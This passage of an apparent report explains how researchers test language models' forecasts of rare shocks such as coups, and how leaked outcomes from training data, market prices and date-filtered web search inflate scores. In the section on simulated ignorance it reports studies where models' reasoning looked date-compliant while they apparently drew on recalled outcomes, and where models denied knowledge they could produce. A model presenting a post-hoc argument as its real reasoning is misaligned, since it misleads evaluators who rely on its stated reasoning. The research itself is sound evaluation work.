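# Testing Language Models' Judgment on Rare Geopolitical Events Without Leaked Answers

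## What it means to test a model's judgment on rare shocks

A language model is an AI system that learns from a large body of text and answers prompts in text. It can estimate the probability of a future event, and researchers have been measuring how good those estimates are since the early 2020s. This is harder to do for shocks, which are rare political or economic events with large consequences, such as coups, outbreaks of war, sovereign defaults or market crashes. A model may have read how a past shock turned out, in which case a correct answer doesn't show foresight. Shocks are also so few that a forecaster can look good or bad by luck for a long time.

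A model might be asked, "Will country X have a successful coup within twelve months?" If such coups have occurred in 2 percent of comparable cases and the model answers 2 percent, the outcome a year later won't be enough to judge whether that was a good answer.

### The question and its rule

In testing, a forecast is a probability for a defined outcome in a defined period. Commentators seldom offer one. In the talk *Edge Master Class 2015*, Tetlock (2015), the psychologist who pioneered forecasting tournaments, reported that people take "could" or "might" to mean anything from about 10 percent to about 85 percent, so nobody can score the accuracy of a column warning that a coup "could" happen.

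Resolution means settling a question as yes or no under rules written in advance. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) provides such a rule for coups. A coup attempt is an illegal and overt move by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the chief executive, and it succeeds if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days, so their attempt failed. Idi Amin's fall in 1979 was not a coup, because the Tanzanian army removed him. When Powell and Thyne checked 14 earlier lists against historical records, they rejected more than 800 entries, including foiled plots, insurgencies and events they could not verify, so two forecasters using different lists would be answering different questions.

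Powell and Thyne still apply the seven-day rule. On August 29, 2026, they provisionally entered a coup attempt in Niger in their data and announced that they would code its outcome within one week. The question's author would also need to decide beforehand whether the seven days may run past the deadline, in case a takeover happens two days before the twelve months end.

The base rate is how often events of a given kind occur in comparable cases. Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts from 1950 to 2010, of which 227 succeeded. Across all countries since 1950, there has been about one successful coup per fifty country-years, or about 2 percent. But the rate depends heavily on which cases are treated as comparable. Africa had 169 of the attempts and Europe had 12. Twelve coups succeeded in 1963 alone, as many as in the whole period from 2003 to 2010. A forecaster has to choose among these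 averages, then decide whether anything about country X this year justifies departing from the chosen one.

### Scoring a forecast of 2 percent

Write *p* for the forecast probability and *y* for the outcome, 1 if a coup succeeds and 0 if none does. Two scores are in common use, and Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, define them as follows:

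Brier score = (*p* − *y*)²

Log score = *y* · log(*p*) + (1 − *y*) · log(1 − *p*)

The Brier score is a squared error between 0 and 1, and lower is better. The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. With natural logarithms, the coup question gives these values:

| Forecast | Brier, no coup | Brier, coup | Log, no coup | Log, coup |
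|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | −0.020 | −3.912 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.8100 | −0.105 | −2.303 |
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.2500 | −0.693 | −0.693 |

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster does best on average by reporting the probability it believes. For the Brier score, if the true probability of a coup is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when *p* equals *q*. When both probabilities are small, the second term is tiny, which causes a separate problem in tests on rare events. The share of correct yes-or-no calls is not a proper scoring rule, and a forecaster who answers "no" to every coup question will be right about 98 percent of the time.

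A good forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 2 in 100 of the countries given a 2 percent chance of a coup should have one. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that occur than to events that do not. Paleka and colleagues show that one can exist without the other, using the example of a conclave where forecasters estimate each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. Someone who answers 1 percent every time is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about the cardinals. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5 percent to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one in five of her 10 percent forecasts came true, but her average Brier score is better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099. Likewise, a model that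 answered 2 percent for every country might be well calibrated, but it would not help a foreign ministry decide which embassy is most at risk.

### What one outcome can tell

Suppose the year passes without a coup. The probability of that outcome was 0.98 under the 2 percent forecast and 0.90 under a rival forecast of 10 percent, a ratio of only 1.09. An observer who initially thought the two forecasts equally likely to be correct would now give the lower one a 52 percent chance of being correct.

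A coup would be more informative. It is five times as probable under the 10 percent forecast as under the 2 percent forecast, so the same observer's confidence in the 2 percent forecast would fall from 50 percent to 17 percent. The coup still wouldn't refute that forecast, because even a forecaster who is exactly right about every country will see a coup follow about one in fifty of her 2 percent forecasts.

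Adding countries helps, but slowly. If fifty countries each have a true coup risk of 2 percent a year, and the risks are independent, there is a 36 percent chance that none has a coup in a given year. In such a year, a model that assigned every country a 0.1 percent risk scores better than one that assigned 2 percent.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) argue in *False Dichotomy Alert* that it is worth trying to improve probability judgments about rare events even if proof of success comes slowly, because governments cannot prepare for every danger and any choice among dangers already rests on such judgments, stated or not. They are responding to critics who consider the exercise hopeless because, for very rare events, "We may have to wait centuries" to learn which forecasters are well calibrated. Their argument is a good reason to attempt the measurement, but it does not shorten the wait for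 outcomes.

### Judgment, recall and copying

A model can score well on the coup question through judgment, by weighing the base rate against information about the country's army, politics and economy to reach a sensible probability. A good score can also have two other sources.

A model can correctly forecast a past shock by recalling it. In August 2023 soldiers in Gabon ended the Bongo family's 56-year rule. A model trained on text from 2024 may remember this when asked to forecast Gabon's year as of January 2023. It need not have seen the question itself, since any later article that mentions the new government would be enough. Whether the model can recall the outcome depends on its training cutoff, the date after which, according to the developer, its training data contains nothing. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) uses the example of whether a country will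 enter a recession by the end of 2023. The model may recall the reported answer if the question resolves before the cutoff, but must reason if it resolves afterwards.

Leakage improves a model's score far more on the few coups than on the many quiet years. Zhang and Stadie model leakage, meaning any information from after the forecast date, as a shift of the honest forecast toward the true outcome. A shift that covers half the distance removes three quarters of the squared error. For Gabon, where a coup occurred, an honest forecast of 2 percent would become 51 percent, and the Brier score would drop from 0.96 to 0.24. In a country where nothing happened, perfect recall would improve the same forecast's score by only 0.0004.

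The other source is copying. ForecastBench, a continuing test of models against people, gives some models the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) found that the forecasts of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. On 26 of 122 questions, the model submitted the exact price. Copying scores well because market prices are fairly accurate. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates that repeating the price would score about 71 on an index where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50. A copied number may be useful to someone who wants a forecast, but it gives no evidence of how the model would forecast a coup on which nobody has opened a market.

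Paleka and colleagues suggest giving the model the human crowd's forecast and measuring its edge over the crowd instead. This keeps a model from scoring well by copying the crowd, but a model that remembers the coup from its training data will still beat the crowd by a wide margin.

### Live tests and backtests

In a live test, researchers record forecasts before the outcome exists and score them once it is known. Paleka and colleagues call this the gold standard because no training data can contain an event that has not happened. However, live tests are slow. A coup question asked on December 5, 2026 may stay open until December 2027, and by then a newer model may well have replaced the one that answered it. ForecastBench ranks a model after about 50 days of forecasts, which Bastani and colleagues consider enough for a reliable estimate on its broad mix of questions, but a twelve-month coup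 question resolves within 50 days only if the coup happens in that time.

In a backtest, researchers ask about events that have already happened and try to restrict the model to what people knew at the time. They can score the answers the same day and reuse the test on the next model. For shocks, the larger advantage is the number of cases. The historical record includes more than two hundred successful coups, while researchers running a live test can expect only a handful a year. The central difficulty in testing judgment on shocks is that a backtest provides enough outcomes, but the model may already know them.

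Researchers disagree about how far a careful backtest can avoid contamination. *WorldReasoner* (2026), a benchmark that extends the backtest approach, rates replays of past dates as immediate, reproducible and controlled for contamination, and live tests as neither immediate nor reproducible. Paleka and colleagues are more doubtful, because search engines return pages with wrong dates and stated cutoffs are "more of a guideline than a guarantee". Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, add that later rounds of training can bring in knowledge from after the cutoff. Prompts that tell a model to ignore what it knows also fail to suppress recall. Each backtest therefore has to demonstrate that it controls contamination, not just claim so in a comparison table.

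Both designs grew out of work on human forecasters. In the 1980s Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about where it was heading, and he began collecting predictions that he could check. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* found specialists barely more accurate than random guessing. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, then sponsored tournaments with more than 400 questions over four years, which identified "superforecasters", people with a proven record of top accuracy. *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (Zou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to language models with Autocast, a set of 6,707 questions from three human tournaments and a news archive sorted by date. Its best model got 65 percent of true-or-false questions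 right, against 92 percent for the human crowd. Fixed sets of this kind become outdated as newer models train on later text, so ForecastBench instead uses a regular supply of questions that nobody can yet answer. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) lists other live tests, including FutureX, Prophet Arena and Daily Oracle, and tests that replay the past, including Bench to the Future and FutureSim. Harford reports that by autumn 2026 the best specialized AI systems had matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, scoring 68.8 against 68.9 on its index.

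The evidence on human superforecasters does not cover rare shocks. Tetlock and colleagues explain that IARPA's organizers deliberately chose questions about events that experts considered 10 to 90 percent likely, which ruled out a question about a coup with a 2 percent chance. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had tested whether the methods for finding and training superforecasters produce teams that can cope with tail risks, and they saw statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink toward zero as events grow rarer. Matching superforecasters on ordinary questions therefore does not show how well a model, or a superforecaster, judges the chance of a coup.

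### Four conditions for a sound test

The model must not have access to the answer. A forecast recorded before the event automatically meets this condition, but a backtest needs evidence that neither the model's training data nor the sources it can search contain the answer.

The questions must be fair, meaning that someone without hindsight could have asked them on the forecast date using the same rule. A set of famous coups is unfair because a model could do well on it by answering 90 percent every time.

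The score must reward forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. The Brier and log scores do this on average, but a prize for first place can undo their effect, because bold forecasts finish first more often than careful ones. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who admitted choosing his answers to maximize his chance of winning rather than the chance that each answer was right.

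Finally, a test on rare shocks needs enough shocks as well as enough questions. If coups occur in 2 percent of country-years, a thousand country-years contain about twenty coups. If several of those result from one regional crisis, the twenty provide less information than twenty unrelated coups would.

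## When the model has already learned the outcome

When a model's training text covers an event such as the 2023 coup in Gabon, the outcome leaves a trace in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to a prompt. Researchers have no reliable way to find and remove what a large model has learned about one month of history, so they have tried to work around it with instructions, statistical checks and specially trained models.

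### How an outcome gets into the weights

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token that actually comes next in a passage more probable. News archives contain reports of an event and later articles about its consequences. After training on enough of these articles, the model assigns a higher probability to words describing the consequences when a prompt mentions the event.

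*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) gives a clear example of a model that had already learned the outcome. On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million US government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares traded up about 318 percent the next day. The researchers gave Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, only the company's name, its ticker symbol and the date July 29, 2020. They asked whether the price had gone up or down, with "unknown" as a third choice. The model assigned a probability of about 0.9999 to "up". If a backtest had shown it the loan announcement and asked for a forecast, it would have scored almost perfectly because it remembered the outcome.

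Leakage can also shift a forecast without supplying a specific answer. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave Meta's Llama 2 excerpts from 1,000 company earnings calls held between September and November 2019. They asked it to predict each company's risks for 2020 using only information available at the time of the call. The term "COVID-19", which did not yet exist, appeared in 6.8 percent of the answers, and in 12.2 percent when the model was not told to ignore later information. Pandemics, disease outbreaks or supply chains came up in 26.6 percent of the predictions for 2020, compared with 19.7 percent of predictions for 2019 based on calls from 2018. A reader could not tell from a single answer whether a warning about supply chains came from prudence or hindsight.

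Sarkar and Vafa also tested the model on outcomes close to coin flips. They gave it biographies of the two leading candidates in US House races from 2014 to 2022 and told it to use only information from before election day. Even in races decided by between half a percentage point and two points, it named the winner 70 to 80 percent of the time. They split any outcome into two parts: the best forecast anyone could have made at the time, and a remainder no one could have predicted. If a model's forecasts correlate with the remainder, the forecasts must contain later information, a problem economists call lookahead bias.

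### Why the stated cutoff is no guarantee

Researchers usually try to avoid leaked answers by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff. But as Paleka and colleagues point out, developers publish that date to warn users when answers may become unreliable, not to certify that a test is free of leaked answers. Some developers, such as the French company Mistral, do not publish a cutoff date.

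The date may also cover only part of the training. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, then tune it on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. For Llama 2, Sarkar and Vafa report that the main text ended in September 2022 but the tuning data ran to July 2023. A tester who knew only the earlier date would wrongly treat ten months of events as unseen. Researchers disagree about how much a model learns about the world from tuning. Paleka and colleagues think later preference data can leak a small amount of information. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) write in *The Memorization Problem* that there is no evidence that training on human feedback extends a model's knowledge.

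Information can also reach a model after training through the system prompt, the standing instructions a company places before a user's message. Paleka and colleagues cite a reported system prompt for Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which stated that Donald Trump was inaugurated on January 20, 2025, although the model behind the service had a cutoff of November 2024.

The same researchers tried to elicit knowledge of events after October 2023, the stated cutoff of the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. When they asked when President Biden met President Xi of China in 2023, the model answered that there was no public record of a specific meeting. After they added a system prompt saying that its cutoff was November 2023, it answered that the two had met on November 15 in San Francisco, although the meeting was not made public until November 8. The researchers could not confirm this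 as leakage, because Reuters had already reported in October on a possible November visit, and the model could have guessed the 15th as the likeliest date. Still, the example shows that a model's denial is poor evidence that it lacks an answer, since changing the system prompt was enough to produce a date and place.

Stated cutoffs often seem to be roughly right. Gao and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B's recall of stock movements fell almost to zero in the year after its December 2023 cutoff. Lopez-Lira and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-4o could recall economic figures from after October 2023. But even when recall collapses overall, a model may still have learned about a few prominent events after the cutoff, and in a test on shocks, those may be most of the cases in which the answer is yes.

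### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

Simulated ignorance means prompting a model to disregard everything after a chosen date. If this worked, the training cutoff would matter much less, and testers could use the whole historical record. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the method in January 2026 on nine models, using about 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The questions covered six subjects, from entertainment to geopolitics.

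They divided the questions by date. By their account, 201 resolved before the earliest cutoff among the nine models, April 2024, so every model could have learned the answers. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff, January 2025, so no model should have known them. The prompts varied in two ways, which gives four combinations:

| | No date instruction | "Use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023" |
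|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | Baseline | Simulated ignorance |
| Reason step by step, then answer | Baseline with reasoning | Simulated ignorance with reasoning |

Each model answered each question three times under each prompt, and the researchers averaged the answers. They then subtracted the average Brier score on the older questions from the average on the newer ones. If simulated ignorance worked and the two sets were equally hard, the difference would be close to zero.

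The instruction closed 48 percent of the original gap. Under the instruction to answer directly, the remaining gap averaged 0.086 for the three models trained to reason at length and 0.064 for the other six. The average across all nine models is about 0.07, which implies a gap of about 0.14 before the instruction.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning made little further difference once the date instruction was in place. Without that instruction, reasoning made the models worse on old questions and better on new ones. Li and colleagues suggest that a model answering directly can recall the outcome, and that writing out an argument disrupts this recall.

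The written reasoning did not reveal the leakage. An automated audit checked for references to anything after the simulated date and found none in 98.8 percent of the reasoning models' answers and 98.2 percent of the other models'. Human annotators agreed with the audit 94 percent of the time in a sample of 36. The reasoning models were also logically consistent more often, at 99.4 percent against 96.7 percent, yet they had a larger gap with step-by-step reasoning, at 0.097 against 0.067. The difference in date compliance is too small to mean much, but both groups still had an advantage on old questions even though nearly all their answers looked clean. Li and colleagues think that reinforcement learning, which rewards both correct answers and compliant-looking reasoning, teaches models to build an acceptable argument for an answer they already have. The experiment cannot confirm that explanation,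 because it compared three models with six others and the models came from several developers.

Two examples from Li and colleagues show how hard it is to tell whether an individual answer comes from recall. When asked whether any new country would join NATO in 2023, one of Google's Gemini models answered 100 percent and cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary, which is plainly recall. Another Gemini model gave a 4 percent chance to a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 1, 2024. Li and colleagues suspect recall here too, but a careful forecaster at the start of 2023 could have reached 4 percent just by knowing that such ceasefires are rare.

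On a different task, newer models show a similar mismatch between their statements and their behavior. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families play survey respondents who had never heard of certain obscure products and organizations. When two of the models were questioned directly, the simulated respondents never claimed to know a real item, in 96 answers per model. But in a separate rating experiment, real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than invented items with similar names. This is only indirect evidence that the problem persists in models newer than those Li and colleagues tested, because the invented names may not match the real ones perfectly and the task was rating items such as food supplements rather than forecasting.

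### Could harder questions explain the gap?

The newer questions in Li and colleagues' test may have been harder than the older ones, which would have lowered the models' scores even without leakage. To check, the researchers compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. These questions came after the September 2024 cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 but, according to the researchers, before the cutoff of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model.

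| Average Brier score | Questions from late 2024 | Questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

Both models answered the same late-2024 questions, so the difficulty of those questions cannot by itself explain the 0.068 difference in their scores. DeepSeek-V3.2 also does not appear to be the better forecaster in general, since it scored slightly worse than GPT-5.1 when neither could know the answers. Between the two periods, GPT-5.1's score worsened by about 0.006 and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.094. If both scores would have changed by the same amount without leakage, then leakage accounts for the 0.088 difference between these changes.

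That condition may not hold. GPT-5.1 is a reasoning model and the tested version of DeepSeek-V3.2 is not, so one may have found the late-2024 questions relatively easier for reasons unrelated to memory. Li and colleagues give no number of questions and no margin of error for the comparison. The number can't be worked out from the sizes of the main groups, because their rule for dividing the questions puts those from late 2024 in neither group. They also list DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so it is uncertain whether the model's training covered the whole quarter.

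Another possible explanation for DeepSeek-V3.2's advantage is that it learned the news leading up to an event, such as the last polls before an election, but not the result. Simulated ignorance would still have failed in that case, because the prompt told the model to ignore everything after January 1, 2023, which includes late polls as well as results.

Two further checks make difficulty less plausible as the main cause. First, each model's score worsened sharply around its own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025. A general rise in difficulty should have affected both at the same time. Second, forecasts that people on Metaculus made in the first two weeks of each question had a Brier score of 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, a difference of only 0.011. Li and colleagues compare this with a gap of 0.13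 for the models, but that figure matches the gap without the date instruction. It is fairer to compare it with the gap of about 0.07 that remained under the instruction, about a sixth of which might be explained by greater difficulty.

Taken together, the comparison of the two models, the human scores and the separate jumps make leakage the best explanation for most of the gap. The comparison alone does not rule out difficulty, and even with all three kinds of evidence, the researchers say they cannot exclude some effect of it.

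### Why shocks may be the hardest outcomes to suppress

Instructing the model to simulate ignorance closed 91 percent of the gap for business questions but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. The remaining difference in Brier score was 0.010 for business and 0.111 for geopolitics.

Li and colleagues hypothesize that news coverage is the reason. An election or a war appears in many articles, each of which adjusts the model's weights in the same direction, while a company's quarterly figure may appear in only a few. They did not test this by counting the articles about each outcome, and they did not check whether the human forecasters found the newer geopolitical questions as easy as the older ones.

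Findings on economic data fit the hypothesis. Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o recalled the prices of prominent stocks better than those of obscure ones, and recent figures better than old ones. By the same pattern, a model would recall a successful coup or a sovereign default well, because journalists mention it whenever they write about the country. However, Li and colleagues studied political questions in general and give no separate result for coups or wars, so applying their finding to shocks is a further inference. Coverage also varies among shocks, so a model may recall the outbreak of a major war in detail but almost nothing about a failed coup in a small country that the English-language press barely covered.

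If the hypothesis is right, instructions fail most often on the few cases where a shock occurred, which are also the cases where leakage improves a score most.

### What models remember of economic history

The same problem arises with recessions and market crashes, where researchers can measure recall precisely because the outcomes are numbers. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the name of a US economic series and a past date, then asked for the value. For dates between 1990 and September 2023, its average error was 0.03 percentage points on the unemployment rate and 0.15 points on quarterly GDP growth. For dates after the model's training cutoff, the errors rose to 0.26 and 0.95 points.

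They also tried an artificial cutoff. They told the model to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether GDP growth in a given quarter would exceed 2.5 percent, as it does in about half of all quarters. The model was right 97.6 percent of the time before 2010 and 98.0 percent afterwards, so the instruction had no visible effect. After the real cutoff its accuracy was 40 percent, but the period they examined, October 2023 to February 2025, contains only five complete quarters. The 98 percent is stronger evidence, since no economist forecasts quarterly growth that well.

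Lopez-Lira and colleagues give a theoretical argument that no set of prompts can show, without further assumptions, whether a model is forecasting an outcome or recalling it. A tester wants to know what the model would have answered if its training had stopped at the forecast date, but can only question a model whose training continued. A correct answer could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real error or the model could be imitating someone who doesn't know the outcome, perhaps by repeating what forecasters believed at the time. Li and colleagues can estimate the size of the leakage only because their comparisons assume that old and new questions are about equally hard.

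*Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for using these models in economics, argues more optimistically that economists can manage training leakage by choosing their model and research design carefully. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Lopez-Lira and colleagues also recommend choosing a suitable model or design, either by using models trained only up to a fixed date or by testing only on later data.

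Economists continued to find the problem in 2026. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models real economic statistics from a past date, such as May 2005, and told them to use no other knowledge from after May 2002. One version of the prompt gave the current date as May 2005, and another gave a date long after the model's release, with the same statistics. A model that followed the instruction would produce the same spread of forecasts in both versions, but none of the models tested did.

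In one of their sample answers, Kimi-K2, a Chinese open model, had to forecast the lower bound of the US central bank's interest rate for May 2006. It cited how fast the bank had raised rates in 1994 and 1999 and arrived at 5.0 percent, the actual rate. The argument looks convincing and uses only old precedents, but readers can't tell from it whether the model reasoned its way to the number or started from it.

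Eliseev and Seleznev also describe how a backtest can overstate how well a model will do in live use even when the model recalls no outcomes. For any date in its training period, the model was trained on speeches, policy details and background reporting that the prompt does not contain, but it will have no such background for next year. Their second test checks for this problem by moving the stated cutoff up to the forecast date. The models failed that test too, but a model that failed the first test may fail the second for the same reason.

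Other recent work relies more on comparisons across dates. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) tests whether GPT-4o's results diverge from those of the older GPT-3.5 in the period after GPT-3.5's training ended. It also builds an investment portfolio using only the model's recall of currency returns, as a benchmark for the model's forecasts. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids the problem by asking models to estimate economic indicators before the official figures come out.

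The largest reported effect comes from *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a regularly updated benchmark of forecasts about markets, weather, electricity demand and political and economic events. On stock-trend questions from January 2023 to June 2024, before the models' cutoffs, the models performed on average 147 percent better than on new data. A gain of that size would raise a score of 30 to about 74. Elsewhere the paper gives 147 percent as the maximum gain instead of the average, so the figure is best treated as a rough indication of the effect's size. The older period may also have been easier to predict. Sarkar and Vafa warn that any comparison of results before and after a cutoff has this weakness. Because the figure covers only stock trends, it can't be used to correct scores on coups or defaults.

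### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest precaution is to leave a gap between the stated cutoff and the first test question. Paleka and colleagues recommend a few months, because a model's real knowledge may extend that far past the stated date. A stricter rule is to use only events that happen after the model's release. Developers normally fix a version's weights when they release it, so training can't have taught it about later events, although a later change to the system prompt could add information.

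Both rules reduce the number of usable questions, though neither makes the model less capable. The GPT-4o version in the studies above had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and came out in August 2024, so the release-date rule discards about ten months of events. That loss is a nuisance for ordinary questions, but it could remove most of the positive cases from a backtest on coups. Even fewer questions remain usable as developers train on more recent text. Eliseev and Seleznev report the same difficulty in economics, where too few figures have appeared since the models' release to judge their forecasts with confidence.

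Some researchers rely mainly on old data and use a small set of later cases as a check, which Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue does not work. With few later cases, even a large drop in accuracy may be statistically undetectable, so finding no significant drop does not prove that the main result is unaffected by leaked answers.

Another approach is to leave the questions alone and measure how much the model remembers. In Gao and colleagues' test, the recall score is the probability that the model puts on "up" plus the probability that it puts on "down" when it sees only a company's name and a date. They then estimate an equation of this form:

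Outcome = *a* + *b* · forecast + *c* · recall + *d* · (forecast × recall) + error

If *d* is positive, the model's forecasts are more informative where its recall is stronger, a sign that memory is helping. For stock returns, a one-step rise in the model's forecast was associated with a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. When recall was one standard deviation higher, that difference grew by 0.067 points, or about a third. In a second application, to companies' investment spending, the corresponding increase was about 12 percent. After the cutoff, the effect of recall was no longer statistically significant in either case.

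The test takes little computation and no retraining, but it requires access to the probabilities behind the model's answer, which a developer may not provide. It also detects contamination without removing it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues stress that failing to find a memory of the outcome is only weak evidence that the model has none, because a different prompt might elicit it.

Confident answers would be harder to use as a sign of memorization when the questions are about rare shocks. A stock rises on roughly half of all days, so a model that confidently answers "up" is probably remembering the outcome. But a model asked whether a coup succeeded in a certain country and year can confidently answer "no" from the base rate alone. The tester could discard the cases in which the model confidently answers "yes", but these would be the best-known coups. The remaining sample would consist of quiet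 years and obscure coups, so a good score on it would be weak evidence of how well the model judges major crises.

Masking removes names and dates to keep the model from recognizing the case, but it often fails. GPT-4o identified the furniture company Ethan Allen, and the right quarter, from an earnings call that Lopez-Lira and colleagues had stripped of names, numbers, places and dates. Sarkar and Vafa found that GPT-4 could name the company in 70 percent of excerpts after they had removed its name. Countries are probably easier to recognize than companies, since there are fewer of them. A profile that mentions 56 years of rule by one family would point to Gabon, but removing such details would take out the information a forecaster needs most.

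Developers could also try to train the knowledge out of a model. Li and colleagues leave open whether such "unlearning" would work better than a prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues object that a tester who sees only the model's answers cannot tell whether the training removed the knowledge of an outcome or only taught the model not to reveal it.

The cleanest remedy is to train a model only on text written before a given date. *NoLBERT* (2025) uses text from 1976 to 1995 for training and text from 1996 for validation. The narrow window also keeps word meanings consistent, since "running a program" once meant organizing an event and later came to mean executing computer code. *DatedGPT* (2026) provides a separate model for each yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024. Sarkar and Vafa point out that old text can still leak the future through how it was selected, as when an archive covers only companies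 that survived to a later year.

This remedy produces weaker models. Each DatedGPT model has about one billion parameters (weights), and the 2024 version correctly answers 39 percent of a standard set of harder grade-school science questions. Gao and colleagues mention a larger dated model with four billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Eliseev and Seleznev describe the dated models they know of as several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones, because training a new large model for every cutoff would be very expensive. The benefit is that testers can ask a model whose training text ends in 1995 about three decades of coups, wars and defaults that it has never read about. Its score would measure a small model's judgment, though, and a foreign ministry deciding which embassy to protect would consult a much larger one.

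## When the search results or the question reveal the outcome

A model whose training ended before a shock can still learn the outcome during a backtest. Most forecasting systems now work as agents that search the web and read pages before giving a probability, and today's web contains the outcome. The question can also reveal the outcome through its wording or through the fact that it can already be graded.

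### Pages that changed after their date

Testers usually try to keep later information out by limiting a search engine to pages from before the forecast date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked how well this works in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and set each question's cutoff to the day it opened. A language model wrote 10 to 20 search queries per question, and the researchers collected about 100 pages per question through Google's date filter and slightly fewer through DuckDuckGo's. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b then compared each page with the question and its correct answer. It scored each page from 0 (no later information, or none that is relevant) to 4 (later information that reveals the answer).

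| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages checked | 38,879 | 34,454 |
| Pages with information from after the cutoff | 33.2% | 34.5% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 3 or 4 (a major clue or the answer) | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| Questions with at least one page scoring 4 (the answer) | 41.0% | 54.8% |

Two people labeled 134 of the pages by hand, and the model's scores matched theirs 76 percent of the time. Most disagreements were between neighboring scores. So the exact rates are uncertain, but the problem is clearly common.

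One of the researchers' geopolitical questions, with a cutoff in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a missile database first published in 2017, to which its editors had added launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article that contained nothing new itself, but the site's related stories included a snippet about a December 2023 launch. For a question about NATO's enlargement, one page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined in 2023, so a tester who checked the printed dates would not have excluded it.

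A page can also leak the outcome by not mentioning an event. For the question of whether the US and Iran would be at war by 2024, Google returned a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war. This kind of leak matters for questions about shocks because it reveals the cases where no shock happened. An updated history of a country will show whether or not it had a coup.

Search results leak more when the cutoff date is older, because editors have had longer to change the pages. On Google, about 46 percent of pages contained information from after the cutoff when it was in 2021 or 2022, compared with 27 percent when it was in 2025. Testers who include older coups to get a larger sample will therefore find more leaked information in their search results.

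To measure the effect on scores, El Lahib and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b forecast 93 questions from 2025, after its training cutoff. With only clean pages, its average Brier score was 0.242, hardly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50 percent. With only the pages that scored 3 or 4, it was 0.108. Leaks would probably improve scores less in an ordinary backtest, because the researchers chose questions for which Google had returned at least one page with the answer, and they gave the model the leaking pages without the seventy or so clean ones that would normally accompany them.

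In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) tested the problem under more ordinary conditions. In September 2026 they recorded what four commercial search services returned for 150 open questions from the prediction markets Polymarket and Kalshi. Once the outcomes were known, they reran some of the same queries for 60 of the questions, using the date filters that three of the services offer. The filtered results effectively revealed the outcome for 43 percent of the questions on Serper, which supplies Google's results, 60 percent on Tavily and 92 percent on Exa. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.224 with Tavily's original results. With the later, filtered results it scored 0.194 on Serper, 0.137 on Tavily and 0.080 on Exa, and the last two improvements were statistically significant. But 44 of the 60 questions concerned sports and culture, where a final score settles the question,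 so the rates may differ for wars.

A stricter filter would not solve this problem. Only 37 percent of the pages that Tao and colleagues recorded had a publication date, so rejecting undated pages would discard most of the evidence, and accepting them would let in pages that reveal the outcome.

### Rankings shaped by later events

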